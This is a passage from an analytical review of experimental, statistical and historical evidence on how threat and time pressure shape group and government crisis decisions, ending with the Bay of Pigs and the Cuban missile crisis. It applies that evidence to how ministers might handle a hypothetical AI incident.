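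The juniors' behaviour is more worrying for a government, because the people who understand the technology will usually be junior to the people deciding. Driskell and Salas cite a flight-simulator study in which captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during the final approach. A quarter of the simulated flights crashed because the first officer did not take control. If the same pressures apply in a cabinet room, an engineer may become less willing to contradict the prime minister at the same time as the prime minister becomes easier to persuade.

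### Teams under threat

Two earlier group experiments had produced conflicting evidence on whether threat concentrates control. In *Group Decision Making under Threat* (1985), Gladstein and Reilly reported that threat restricted information but did not concentrate control in a management simulation called the Tycoon game. Argote, Turner and Fichman varied uncertainty as well as threat in *To Centralize or Not to Centralize* (1989), and threat-rigidity researchers cite their experiment as evidence that control does become concentrated.

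In *Power to the Edge… Also under Threat?*, Kamphuis (2010) argues that the choice of task has limited what such studies can show. Management games produce real teamwork on complex problems but give the experimenter little control. Simple tasks, such as deciding which of two patterns contains more white, are easy to control but do not require people to depend on each other. He and his colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research institute, built a computer platform intended to combine the advantages of both.

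They recruited 81 civilians to plan a group's evacuation from hostile territory, and analysed 26 three-person teams. One member handled intelligence, another logistics, and the third led as head of operations. Each had information the others lacked. Messages kept arriving about snipers, snow and broken vehicles, mixed with irrelevant ones such as greetings from home, and the members had to decide which to open and pass on.

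Half the teams worked in a climate chamber, believing that the experimenters might cut the oxygen to the level found at 6,000 metres. A physician had told them they might suffer headaches, palpitations, vomiting or fainting. The oxygen level never changed.

| What changed under threat | How the researchers measured it | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Members opened fewer relevant but hidden messages | Computer log | 0.72 |
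| Members had less of an overview | Questionnaire | 1.03 |
| Leaders exerted more control | Questionnaire | 1.17 |
| Leaders invited less participation | Questionnaire | 0.76 |
| Members deliberated less | Content of e-mails | 1.05 |
| Members coordinated information less well | Computer log | 0.90 |
| Members forwarded fewer messages that colleagues had missed | Computer log | 0.71 |
| Plans contained more errors | Count of errors | 2.06 |

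The pattern is close to what Staw, Sandelands and Dutton predicted in 1981, and the effect on errors is very large for this kind of research. The results for hidden messages, participation and forwarding are less secure. The reported significance levels match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and these three results would miss the usual threshold in a two-sided test. All the effect sizes are imprecise because each condition had only 13 teams.

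Distraction is another possible explanation, besides threat-rigidity. People who expect to faint may keep checking how they feel, and that alone could make them miss messages and plan badly. Leaders' tighter control is harder to explain this way. A minister in an AI incident would probably not be in physical danger, but might be just as distracted by calls from journalists or the thought of having to resign.

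The difference in tasks may explain why Kamphuis's leaders became more controlling while the senior men in the tear-gas experiment deferred to their partners. Accepting a one-word answer from a partner takes no effort and may be a relief. In the evacuation exercise, a leader who wanted the others' knowledge had to ask for it, read it and fit it into the plan. Stressed leaders might well accept a simple recommendation more readily and still avoid the discussion that would show whether it is right.

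Kamphuis and his colleagues repeated the exercise with 174 officer cadets in 58 teams. Threat again harmed coordination, and it weakened members' knowledge of who knew what, but only in teams without prior training on how expertise was divided among them. This suggests the damage depends on preparation.

Threat can make groups more cooperative. *Anticipatory Threat Mitigates the Breakdown of Group Cooperation* describes an experiment in which 105 people, in groups of three, decided how much to contribute to a common fund while under threat of electric shocks. The threat reduced free riding, which means benefiting from the fund without contributing a fair share. However, willingness to cooperate may not help much if nobody on a team has noticed what a colleague needs to know.

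Centralizing may be difficult even when a government has good reasons to do it. *Asymmetry in structural adaptation* reports on 93 four-person teams in a command-and-control simulation, some of which had to change their structure partway through. Teams found it harder to switch from decentralized to centralized decisions than the reverse. A government that normally leaves technology to separate regulators might face the harder switch if the prime minister's office took over in the middle of an incident.

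### When nobody can judge the expert

In a study of 40 three-person teams, influence went to the expert members when they were competent and otherwise to the leaders. This is sensible if the team can tell who is competent. Engineers can often tell by asking a colleague to explain a diagnosis and checking the steps, but most ministers could not check an explanation of why an AI system ignored its instructions.

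In the tear-gas experiment, the students knew nothing about Webster's ability at the task, so they judged him by rank and rated him as more capable when he was a lieutenant. A cabinet that cannot judge its experts might likewise let the most senior person decide, or follow the adviser with the grandest title. It could also mistake confidence for competence, which might favour a developer's chief executive over the engineer who had read the logs.

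So having an expert present may not be enough. Besides asking about an adviser's record, ministers could have a second specialist examine the logs separately and see whether the two agree. They would need to arrange this before the crisis.

### The laboratory record on groupthink

Groupthink has been less successful in the laboratory. By 1998 Esser could find only eleven experimental studies of it. Each tested whether some of Janis's proposed causes of groupthink produced some of its symptoms, and almost every study used a different task. In one, students ranked the items they would want after a fire at sea. In another, students played prison administrators dealing with a riot.

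| Antecedent | What the experiments found |
|---|---|
| Cohesion | Of seven studies, two found no effect, one found the opposite of the prediction, and four gave weak or mixed support. |
| Isolation from outsiders | In the only study, isolated groups discussed fewer options and decided worse, but consulted experts more. |
| A leader who pushes a solution | Four studies supported the prediction and one had mixed results. |
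| No methodical procedure | Three studies gave some support and one found no effect. |

Cohesion, which Janis thought the most important antecedent of groupthink, is the one the evidence most clearly fails to support. In some studies, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less, perhaps because people who trust each other find it easier to disagree. Esser also describes Mullen and colleagues' meta-analysis of nine experiments, which found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality. It did find hints that cohesion harmed decisions in larger groups and in groups united by members' liking for each other rather than by commitment to the task.

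Turner, Pratkanis, Probasco and Leve (1992) found more evidence that threat affects group decisions. They made some groups cohesive by giving them labels and having members discuss what they had in common. They threatened some groups by saying that a recording of a poor performance would be shown in training classes. Cohesive groups under threat made poor decisions, as Janis would have predicted. But groups with neither cohesion nor threat did equally badly, which his theory does not explain. Conflict theory might explain it, since groups with little at stake and no bond have little reason to make an effort.

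In a further experiment, some groups worked under the same groupthink conditions but had an excuse available if they did badly. They made better decisions than the groups without one. The members seem to have been protecting their reputation, and a threat to reputation is closer to what politicians face than tear gas is. The result also suggests that a minister might think more clearly if the first decision were openly provisional, because correcting it later would be less embarrassing, but the experiment did not test this.

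Accountability can help decisions as well as harm them. Kroon, 't Hart and van Kreveld told some groups of students in the prison-riot exercise that they would be held accountable. These groups found it harder to agree, shared influence more equally and took fewer risks than groups that were not held accountable. A second study found similar results for men but not for women. Ministers are always accountable to somebody, so experiments on students who answer to nobody may make ministers' decisions look worse than they are.

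*Perceived Threat, Cohesion, and Group Problem Solving in Intergroup Conflict* used a simulation in which groups clashed over values and scarce resources, and scored their problem-solving partly on Janis's symptoms of groupthink. Large increases in perceived threat went with worse problem-solving whether cohesion rose or stayed the same. The study related changes in the groups' own reports to one another, so poor problem-solving may also have made members feel more threatened.

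### From students to ministers

Being a minister is not enough to make someone immune to effects found in students. Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, examined 162 treatments from experiments run on both elites and ordinary people, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups decide. This weakens the common objection that politicians are unlike students because they have experience, chose a stressful career, and were selected by voters and parties.

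*Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2018) compared how elected politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and ordinary citizens responded to decision problems. The politicians were more inclined to persist with a course they had already invested in and to favour whichever policy the question presented as the status quo. Both tendencies would make it harder to revise an emergency measure, which is one of the five tests of coherent technical policy. But participants in these comparisons answered alone and without an emergency, so the results cannot show whether politicians in a group respond to threat as the Dutch civilians did.

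The stakes and the length of the tasks differ even more. The Duke students could win $9.99 in a session of 30 to 45 minutes, while a cabinet might be responsible for many lives over several days, with little sleep. High stakes could make ministers more careful or more frightened, and none of these experiments shows which effect would be stronger. The experiments also leave out accumulated fatigue, so they may underestimate how badly people decide after several nights of little sleep.

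When nobody on one of Kamphuis's teams opened a message, its contents were lost, whereas a minister has officials to read incoming reports and raise what matters. These officials ought to protect a government against narrowed attention, provided that they are less stressed than the minister and know what to look for. If they are under the same threat, they will filter out some information before the minister filters out more. Driskell and Salas suggest that stress might make small groups more open and large organisations more centralised, because a leader in a pair has only one other person to ask, while the head of a large organisation can withdraw to a few trusted subordinates.

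Members of a laboratory group have also usually just met, and they can change their minds without consulting anybody. *Resolve, Accept or Avoid Effects of Group Conflict*, a study of foreign-policy decisions, treats a cabinet as a single group only if its members are similarly free, and as a coalition if their parties have bound them to positions. In a coalition, a minister who will not change position may have taken in all the new information but be unable to act on it until a party leader agrees. Experiments on threatened teams are therefore a better guide to a small crisis committee of officials than to a cabinet of rival parties, where much of the delay may come from negotiation rather than stress.

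## Statistical and comparative studies of real crises

Real crises involve high stakes, lack of sleep and layers of officials, which laboratory experiments leave out. But researchers can't vary the pressure on leaders while keeping the crisis the same, so they score past crises on how leaders decided and how things turned out, and look for patterns across them.

### Nineteen American crises

Herek and colleagues tested whether careful decision-making goes with better results. They read historical accounts of the deliberations in 19 international crises that American presidents faced between 1947 and 1973, and counted how many of the seven symptoms of defective decision-making appeared in each. Outside experts rated how each crisis had affected American interests and the level of international conflict. Crises with more symptoms tended to turn out worse on both ratings, with correlations slightly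 above 0.6 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

If faulty process caused the bad outcomes, process quality matters a great deal. But 19 cases give only a rough estimate. These crises are not a random sample of all crises, and even if they were, the 95 per cent interval for a correlation of 0.6 would run from about 0.2 to 0.8.

Using outside experts meant that no one scored both process and outcome, but it did not remove hindsight, because the scorers knew from the histories how each crisis had ended. The histories have a similar bias, since participants in a success like to remember careful deliberation and writers who study a failure look for its faults. These biases could produce a correlation between process and outcome even if process made no difference.

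In *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, Welch (1989) challenged the study by re-examining the missile crisis, the best documented of its 19 cases. He argued that Herek and his colleagues had relied on sources that new evidence showed to be incomplete. Records of the American deliberations were only then becoming available, as Welch and Blight explained in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, which introduced some of the transcripts. Welch questioned the study's criteria as well as its scores. If a crisis that ended well had many of the symptoms on the checklist, either the link between process and outcome is weaker than it looked or the checklist measures the wrong things.

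Herek and his colleagues replied in the same journal, defending their favourable rating of the missile crisis and accusing Welch in the title of "major errors". The dispute over this one case has a limited effect on the overall correlation. Suppose, with invented figures, that the average crisis had 2.5 symptoms with a standard deviation of 2, and that the missile crisis turned out one standard deviation better than average. Raising its score from no symptoms to five would then lower a correlation of 0.62 to about 0.5. The other 18 crises are a greater worry because their records were poorer. If even the best documented case had important gaps, nobody can be confident about the rest.

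The direction of causation is also uncertain. When a crisis starts to go badly, leaders lose sleep, quarrel and stop returning to options they rejected earlier, so bad events may produce the symptoms. A very hard problem can also cause both the symptoms and the bad outcome. If every available option is poor, a group will have few to consider and will probably get a bad result however well it works.

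The link between defective decision-making and poor outcomes is harder to find outside foreign policy. Choi and Kim (1999), in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, studied 30 teams in organisations that faced impending crises. The symptoms of defective decision-making did not significantly predict how well the teams performed. The signs of groupthink formed two clusters, one of which was associated with better performance. A company team's performance is a different measure from an expert's rating of the national interest, and 30 teams are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that the correlation found among presidents applies to every group under threat.

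### Leadership and procedure compared with time and stress

Herek and his colleagues examined the link between a faulty process and a bad outcome. Schafer and Crichlow (1996), in *Antecedents of groupthink*, built on their work and asked what causes the faults in the first place. Five conditions predicted them:

- The group had no tradition of impartial leadership.
- It had no tradition of methodical procedure.
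- It overestimated itself.
- Its members were closed-minded.
- They pressed each other to agree.

A recent failure did not predict faulty processing, and nor did similarity among the members, although Janis had expected both to matter.

The last three conditions on the list are less informative than the first two. Janis treated them as categories of groupthink symptoms, and a closed-minded group will almost by definition take in information selectively.

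In their next study, *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (2002), Schafer and Crichlow coded 31 decisions made between 1975 and 1993 and asked 21 foreign-policy experts to rate the outcomes. Situational factors, including stress and time constraints, made very little difference to the outcomes or to how well the groups processed information. Group structure and the quality of information processing were both significantly related to national interests and to the level of conflict.

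*Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations* (Schafer and Crichlow, 2010) extended the work to 39 cases across nine administrations. According to a review by the retired American diplomat Barry Fulton, it examined 37 variables: 11 describing the situation, 11 the structure of the group, eight its process and seven the leader's personality. Only one of the 11 situational variables was statistically significant. If none of the 11 had a real effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be 43 per cent. The same caution applies to the other variables, since 37 is a very large number for 39 cases.

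The longest example in Schafer and Crichlow's book is the American decision to invade Iraq in 2003. They found that the group that made it was biased, quarrelsome and isolated. The administration had many months to deliberate, so a government can decide badly even with plenty of time, and an extra week will not necessarily repair a poor process.

These results count against the simple claim that more pressure reliably produces worse decisions. But pressure could still do harm in several ways that would not show up in this kind of study.

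One objection is that the cases may not differ enough in how much pressure the leaders were under. If stress had a correlation of 0.5 with poor processing across all government decisions, from the routine to the desperate, but varied only a third as much among those that reached the president's desk, the correlation among those cases would be about 0.19. A study of 31 cases would usually miss a correlation that small, and would miss even a true correlation of 0.3 more than six times in ten. This objection applies most strongly to the 19 Cold War crises. The later cases are more varied and include the Carter administration's handling of the Shah of Iran and the Reagan administration's handling of President Marcos of the Philippines.

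Stress might also cause bad decisions indirectly, through the factors that did predict them. In Kamphuis's evacuation exercise, threat made leaders more controlling and reduced deliberation. If the same thing happens in a cabinet, an analysis that includes both stress and pressure to agree will attribute the harm to pressure to agree, even though stress caused that pressure. This is less plausible for a tradition of methodical procedure, because the tradition predates the crisis.

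Preparation may also determine whether pressure does any harm. Among Kamphuis's officer cadets, some of the harm appeared only in untrained teams. If pressure severely harms badly organised governments but has little effect on well-organised ones, its average effect could still be small. Testing this properly would take far more than 39 cases, because each combination of pressure and organisation needs enough examples.

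Leadership and procedure therefore seem to be a better guide than pressure to how a government will perform, and pressure seems dangerous mainly to governments whose leadership and procedures are both poor. This is fairly discouraging for AI incidents, because a government may have a practised procedure for floods or terrorism but none that involves model engineers.

Another weakness of all the studies that rate outcomes is that outcomes also depend on the adversary. Fulton notes, and Schafer and Crichlow acknowledge, that the 2010 model leaves out what the adversary was doing. A president who deliberates well may still face an opponent who deliberates better. The developer of a faulty AI system would usually be trying to help the government, but an attacker misusing an AI system would not.

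### Simpler messages before wars

Some researchers avoid scoring whole decisions and measure the language that leaders use. Integrative complexity is a score for how far a text distinguishes several viewpoints and connects them. Scorers use a scale from 1 to 7 and look at the structure of the reasoning rather than at whether they agree with it. Here are three invented statements about an AI incident:

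| Score | Statement | Reason for the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The model attacked our hospitals, so it must be shut down." | It recognises one consideration. |
| 3 | "A shutdown would protect the hospitals. It would also stop the engineers from tracing the attack." | It recognises two considerations but does not connect them. |
| 5 | "The trace needs six hours and the hospitals can work offline until tonight, so we should trace first and shut the model down at eight." | It connects the considerations in a single judgement. |

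In 1977 the psychologists Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock applied the measure to leaders' communications from five crises. The crises of 1914 and of Korea in 1950 led to war, while the Moroccan crisis of 1911, the Berlin blockade of 1948 and the Cuban missile crisis ended peacefully. Complexity was lower in the crises that led to war. As the climax approached, it fell in 1914 and rose during the Cuban missile crisis.

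Leaders were under extreme stress in both 1914 and 1962, so the contrast between the two crises suggests that stress does not inevitably simplify thought. But the comparison involves only five crises, however many messages the researchers scored. If the two that led to war had the lowest scores, chance alone would produce that ordering one time in ten. The same researchers, with Ramirez, later reported that United Nations speeches on the Middle East from 1947 to 1976 were less complex before wars. This adds wars to the evidence, though the diplomats who gave the speeches were often not the people making the decisions.

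It is also unclear whether simple thinking leads to war. A government that has already chosen to fight has no reason to write a balanced note to its enemy, so the note's simple language may result from that decision. Public statements are especially hard to interpret because their purpose is to persuade. Tetlock's 1979 study of Janis's cases, which Esser describes, used such statements and found that leaders in the groupthink cases spoke more simply about the issues and more favourably about their own side. Contrary to groupthink theory, they were not more negative about their opponents.

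A complex argument is also not necessarily a good one. When Tetlock and Tyler scored the British debate of the 1930s over Nazi Germany, Churchill's arguments were less complex than Chamberlain's, yet he was right about Hitler. A minister who says "switch it off now" may have understood an AI incident better than a colleague with a more balanced view. The measure is more useful for comparing one person's private messages over time, since a sudden drop in complexity might show that an exhausted official has stopped considering alternatives.

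The political scientist Ole Holsti studied the diplomatic documents of 1914 to learn what leaders believed about their choices. As the crisis intensified, leaders became more concerned with time. They saw few options for themselves and described their actions as necessary, but thought their enemies were still free to choose. If each side believes only the other can stop, neither will make the concession that might prevent a war.

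Holsti's findings fit the idea that stress narrows attention, but leaders may also have seen few options because few were left. On 1 August the Kaiser asked whether Germany could send its army only against Russia, and his chief of staff, Moltke, replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of so many men. The general staff had lost that option years earlier, when it prepared only one plan, for a war on two fronts. A government whose only prepared legal power over AI companies was to ban a product might similarly feel that an incident had left it no other choice.

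### Israel in 1967 and 1973

Comparing calmer and more stressful moments within one government avoids some of these problems, because many of the institutions stay the same. In the article that Boin reprints, Brecher divided Israel's crises of 1967 and 1973 into phases according to how much threat, time pressure and danger of war its leaders perceived. He and another specialist then coded each decision for, among other things, whether leaders had reached it by routine, calculation or feeling, and whether it had a precedent in Israel's earlier crises.

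In the phase of lowest stress, decision-makers used routine procedures for four of the five decisions. In the second-highest phase, they based seven of 11 decisions on calculation and only one on feeling. At the peak, they relied noticeably more on feeling. This roughly matches conflict theory, which predicts that careful thought increases as stress rises from a low level and declines somewhat at the extreme.

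The results on precedent are harder to reconcile with threat-rigidity, which predicts that threatened people will fall back on familiar responses. No decision in the lowest-stress phase was unprecedented. As stress increased, the number rose to three of nine, then four of 11, and eight of 12 at the peak. Leaders may have done new things because they faced new situations, but stress did not prevent them from doing so.

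Israel's leaders also kept looking for information. During the most stressful week of 1967, they again postponed the decision on war and sent Meir Amit, head of the Mossad intelligence service, to Washington to find out what the Americans thought. Brecher coded this as a calculated decision without precedent.

Israel made one of its most damaging choices in the calmest phase of the 1973 crisis. In early October, ministers put off further discussion of the Arab build-up until the 7th, and Egypt and Syria attacked on the 6th. Brecher coded the postponement as a decision based on feeling, driven by a "rooted belief", past experience and the cost of mobilising. He also coded it as one that the ministers considered marginal. In conflict theory's terms, they did not think carrying on as before was dangerous. An AI incident could go wrong in the same way if officials treated the first strange reports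 as a routine fault and put off discussing them for a few days.

The evidence is limited to 37 decisions before and during the two crises, all from one country with unusually long experience of military danger. The two coders agreed well (0.85 on average), but both were specialists who knew what had happened. The comparison of phases also mixes peacetime and wartime decisions. All four calculated decisions in the rising-stress phase date from October 1973, after fighting had begun, so the demands of running a war may explain them better than the level of stress.

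### Where decisions go in a crisis

't Hart, Rosenthal and Kouzmin argued in 1993 that the thesis that crises centralize decision-making came largely from studies of confrontations between states, which presidents and prime ministers naturally dominate. They found seven other patterns of decision-making in riots, disasters and sieges.

| Pattern | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informal decentralization | People at a lower level take over decisions, whatever the plan says. | In December 1975 a train hijacking had overloaded the Dutch ministers' crisis centre, so the mayor of Amsterdam took a leading part in handling a second siege. |
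| Formal decentralization | Leaders delegate authority in advance. | American presidents authorised some commanders to launch a nuclear counterattack if a first strike disabled Washington. |
| Bureaucratic politics | Agencies bargain and compete over the response. | The American armed services competed in planning the rescue of hostages in Iran. |
| Non-decision | Leaders overlook a choice, leave it to others or choose not to act. | After the 1985 Heizel stadium disaster in Brussels, officials at the ground never considered stopping the television broadcast. |
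| Paralysis | Events overwhelm the people in charge. | In the 1960s a mayor of Amsterdam ignored notes warning him that a mob was turning on a newspaper. |
| Situational dominance | Events force people on the spot to act alone. | East German guards opened the Berlin Wall in 1989 under pressure from the crowd. |
| Strategic evasion | Leaders insist that the problem belongs to somebody else. | The Thatcher government treated the miners' strike of 1984–85 as a matter of law and order. |

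Moving away from central control sometimes helped. After an explosion damaged the Apollo 13 spacecraft in 1970, flight managers on the ground gradually gave the astronauts a larger role in bringing it home. The astronauts had felt the explosion and understood how serious it was sooner than the managers did.

At Heizel, a strict hierarchy helped paralyse the police. For 25 minutes, junior officers watched the fighting between football supporters grow worse. They had no clear orders, could not reach their commander, and were not allowed to contact anyone above him. The crowd panic that followed killed 39 people. An engineer in a regulator's office could be in a similar position if she saw an AI system spreading but only her absent director could call the ministry.

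These examples show that crises do not always centralize decisions, but not how often the alternatives occur, because 't Hart and his co-authors chose them to illustrate each pattern. They also make a more testable claim, that agencies put their rivalries aside when people believe they have minutes or hours, and resume them when people believe they have longer. If this is right, conflicting orders from different agencies may be a bigger problem on the third day of an AI incident than in the first hour.

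*Models of crisis decision making and the 1990-91 Gulf War* partly challenges this. It also found that bureaucratic politics diminishes in crises, but the crisis it studied left months for deliberation before the fighting started. It found that presidents had most power over what went on the agenda and which option to choose, while bureaucratic politics better explained how officials had formulated the options. So a prime minister might settle an AI incident personally but still choose from a list that two competing agencies had written.

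Hermann and Dayton studied 81 cases, including terrorist attacks, chemical spills, currency crises and wars. Policymakers perceived a serious threat in 77 of them, and the researchers sorted those 77 by whether the policymakers had anticipated the event and how much time they thought they had.

| | Anticipated, more time | Surprise, more time | Anticipated, short time | Surprise, short time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
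| Number of cases | 39 | 16 | 7 | 15 |
| Authority contracted to the top | 46% | 67% | 67% | 61% |
| Unsure what the crisis was | 73% | 65% | 62% | 47% |
| Unsure how to resolve it | 73% | 90% | 62% | 53% |
| One dominant view of the problem | 83% | 75% | 92% | 100% |
| Developed options | 65% | 83% | 45% | 71% |
| Choices followed from earlier decisions | 18% | 33% | 12% | 71% |

Authority usually moved upwards when a crisis came as a surprise or left little time to decide, and more often than not it spread out when neither was true. This supports the centralization thesis for acute crises, though authority did not contract in about four of every ten cases that combined surprise and short time.

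Policymakers who were surprised and short of time were the least likely to be unsure what the crisis was or how to resolve it, even though they presumably knew the least about what was happening. In every such case, one view of the problem dominated. Hermann and Dayton suggest that leaders in this position assume they know what is going on, or feel that they ought to, and warn that such leaders may find it hard to take in negative feedback. In an AI incident, this could easily lead a government to target the wrong system and then be reluctant to admit the mistake.

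The same leaders developed options in 71 per cent of cases, more often than those who had time and warning. Leaders who were short of time but had anticipated the event had the worst record, perhaps because they followed an existing plan. Hermann and Dayton give Hurricane Katrina in 2005 as an example. President George W. Bush believed that the new Department of Homeland Security would carry out its plans, but the department had concentrated on terrorism. A plan for "an AI incident" could similarly discourage ministers from asking whether the incident they face is the one the planners had in mind.

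These figures call for some caution. Graduate students wrote the case studies, and the project discarded roughly 30 per cent for poor quality or missing information. Trained pairs of coders scored the rest, but they had to infer what policymakers perceived from accounts written afterwards. The researchers counted a difference as significant at a probability of 0.10, twice the usual threshold. They report that authority decentralized in 60 per cent of the anticipated cases with more time, but their own table shows it contracting in 46 per cent, and the two figures add up to more than 100 per cent. Several percentages for the smallest group, such as 92 per cent, are impossible with seven cases, so they must be based on a different number of cases from the one stated.

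The students also selected crises that the literature already discussed, so they were unlikely to include emergencies that a competent agency ended in an afternoon. Junior officials probably handle such emergencies without calling a minister. Leaving them out would make centralization look more common than it is and hide much of what governments do well.

Even a reliable count would not show that urgency causes centralization. Boin, Kuipers and Wolbers (2024), in *The politics of crisis management in the Netherlands*, point out that leaders who want more power have a reason to call a problem a crisis, or to let it grow into one. Laws can also determine in advance who takes charge. After a fireworks explosion in 2000 and a bar fire a few months later, the Netherlands created 25 safety regions, in each of which the mayor of the largest city directs the response to a crisis. Authority then moves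 to that mayor because of a statute, regardless of how much stress officials are under. An AI incident may likewise come under whichever minister an older emergency law names, even if that law's drafters were thinking of floods or bombs.

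## What the records show of the Bay of Pigs and the Cuban missile crisis

In April 1961 President John F. Kennedy sent about 1,400 Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them at the Bay of Pigs within three days. In October 1962 Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and after 13 days the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove them. Janis treated the decision to invade as a model of groupthink and the missile crisis as a model of how to avoid it. Kennedy consulted many of the same people both times. He had almost three months to think about the invasion but chose his response to the missiles in less than a week, so lack of time cannot explain why he did worse in 1961.

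### The plan Kennedy inherited

The Eisenhower administration approved a covert programme against Castro in March 1960. The CIA's internal history, *The Bay of Pigs Operation*, devotes a volume to how the agency's policy developed before Kennedy took office in January 1961. By then the CIA was already training Cuban exiles for an invasion. If Kennedy cancelled it, more than a thousand disappointed men would be free to tell reporters that he had lost his nerve.

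Few people examined the plan. The CIA kept its own intelligence analysts, who might have judged whether Cubans would rise up against Castro, out of the planning. Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge of the operation, gave the agency's main presentation at a White House meeting on 6 April, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on that meeting. Kennedy therefore relied on the plan's chief advocate to tell him about its weaknesses.

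Some people objected to the invasion plan. In February Kennedy twice asked his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, whether the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA still disagreed about Cuba, and asked to hear about any differences, according to a chronology reproduced by the A-Mark Foundation. A week later his aide Arthur Schlesinger warned him in a memo that nobody could disguise American involvement. In *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Bowles)*, Bowles (1961) told the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, that he found the plan "profoundly disturbing", but Kennedy seems never to have seen it. Senator William Fulbright spoke against the invasion at a meeting on 4 April. Schlesinger said little in the meetings and later reproached himself for it.

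These objections were mostly political or moral. Nobody with the necessary knowledge criticized the military plan in detail in front of the president. The group hardly tested the plan's assumptions that the landing would encourage an uprising, that exile pilots could destroy Castro's air force, and that the men could escape to the mountains if they failed. In March Kennedy asked for a less conspicuous landing site, and the planners moved the invasion to the Bay of Pigs, where about 80 miles of difficult terrain separated the beach from those mountains.

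Later scholars have found less groupthink in these events than Janis did. Roderick Kramer, in *Revisiting the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam Decisions 25 Years Later*, concludes that much of the evidence released since Janis wrote does not support his account. He gives more weight to misleading advice and to Kennedy's political calculations. During the 1960 campaign, Kennedy had attacked the previous administration as weak on Cuba, which made the invasion plan hard to abandon. Bertram Raven's *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) keeps more of the group explanation. He suggests the advisers had a "runaway norm", a shared standard that pushed them towards ever more extreme positions.

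There is good evidence that the advice Kennedy received about the Bay of Pigs was misleading. In November 1960 CIA planners had concluded that a force of this kind could not hold a beach without help from the American military, but this judgement apparently never reached him. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, reported that the original version of the plan had a "fair chance" of success. The officer who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of about three to one against.

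In the CIA's internal history of the Bay of Pigs, the agency's historian blames the policymakers' demand for deniability, which he calls an "albatross" around the planners' necks. He had reason to defend his agency, but deniability did affect the operation. On 16 April, the evening before the landing, Kennedy cancelled a second air raid because it would have exposed the American role. Castro's surviving aircraft then knocked out two of the exiles' supply ships. Rusk had advised the cancellation, yet he told senators two weeks later that there had been "no hasty last-minute decisions", according to the CIA's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Hearing on Cuba* (1961).

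If bad advice was the main problem, a more argumentative cabinet would have helped only if one of its members could check the CIA's claims. Ministers would be in a similar position after an AI incident if they had only the developer's account of what the system could do.

### The White House recordings

Historians have a much better source for October 1962, because Kennedy secretly recorded many of the meetings. According to Welch and Blight, his brother Robert, the attorney general, was the only other participant who may have known. Kennedy could have been performing for the tape, but he regarded the recordings as his private property and had little reason to expect outsiders to hear them.

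The tapes are hard to transcribe. According to a foreword to the John F. Kennedy Library's *Cuban Missile Crisis Meetings* (1962), all transcripts are "imperfect abstracts" of conversation because sound quality and listeners' hearing vary. Sheldon Stern, formerly the library's historian, found many errors in the best-known transcripts, edited by Ernest May and Philip Zelikow, and in 2003 Zelikow invited other scholars to submit corrections, as History News Network reports. The recordings also have gaps. Only written minutes exist for the meeting at which Kennedy chose the blockade, and he did not record the small meeting that settled the missile trade.

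Historians have used the tapes to correct participants' accounts. In his memoir *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy presented himself as a steady opponent of an air strike. *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007) traces the heroic view of his role to this book, which he prepared with the help of the president's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis in American Memory*, Stern compares this portrait with the tapes and rejects it. On the first evening, for example, Robert Kennedy wondered aloud whether they could "sink the *Maine* again or something", meaning they might find or stage an incident to justify an attack. If a participant's memoir can be this wrong about a famous meeting, accounts of unrecorded crises deserve considerable suspicion.

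One well-recorded case can show who proposed what and when, and that a government is capable of, for example, reconsidering a first impulse within days. We cannot infer from it how often governments manage this, or how Khrushchev would have responded to a different choice.

### From air strike to blockade

Bundy told the president about the missiles at 8.45 on the morning of Tuesday 16 October, and the advisers met shortly before noon. By the end of the meeting Kennedy had more or less decided on an air strike against the missiles. "We're certainly going to do number one," he said of that option, in the transcript published by the John F. Kennedy Library. He left open only whether to attack airfields as well or to invade. Bundy asked whether they had definitely ruled out a political approach, and another adviser, probably General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied that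 they would develop both approaches.

At this first meeting, Taylor suggested a blockade as an addition to an air strike. That evening the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed it as a separate course between diplomacy and an attack, though he admitted it had "major defects". He complained that nobody had thought through what would happen after a strike, and asked for papers overnight on each option and its likely consequences. If the State Department and the Pentagon disagreed, he wanted both views on paper. The transcript by Naftali and Zelikow, in *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, shows that he pressed this request several times.

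The group moved towards caution unevenly. On Thursday morning new photographs revealed more missile sites, and several advisers began to favour a larger attack.

| | Tuesday 16 October | Thursday 18 October, morning | Saturday 20 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Kennedy | Expected to bomb at least the missiles | Asked why the new photographs favoured a larger attack | Blockade, with a strike ready within days |
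| Robert McNamara | Proposed a blockade as one option, with doubts | Thought no military action short of invasion worth considering | Blockade, then negotiation |
| Dean Rusk | Set out a sudden strike or a build-up of pressure with allies | Considered declaring war, after consulting Khrushchev | Blockade, and no surprise attack |
| Robert Kennedy | Raised invasion and a possible pretext for it | Asked about bombing both missiles and aircraft | Blockade first, then a strike if work continued |

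Also on Thursday, Rusk read out a note from Charles Bohlen, an expert on the Soviet Union. Bohlen called belief in a limited, quick strike "an illusion" and advised Kennedy to write privately to Khrushchev first. That evening opinion moved towards a blockade. On Friday Kennedy met the Joint Chiefs, who still wanted to attack, and then left to campaign in Chicago. While he was away his advisers split into groups, wrote up the competing plans and criticised each other's drafts.

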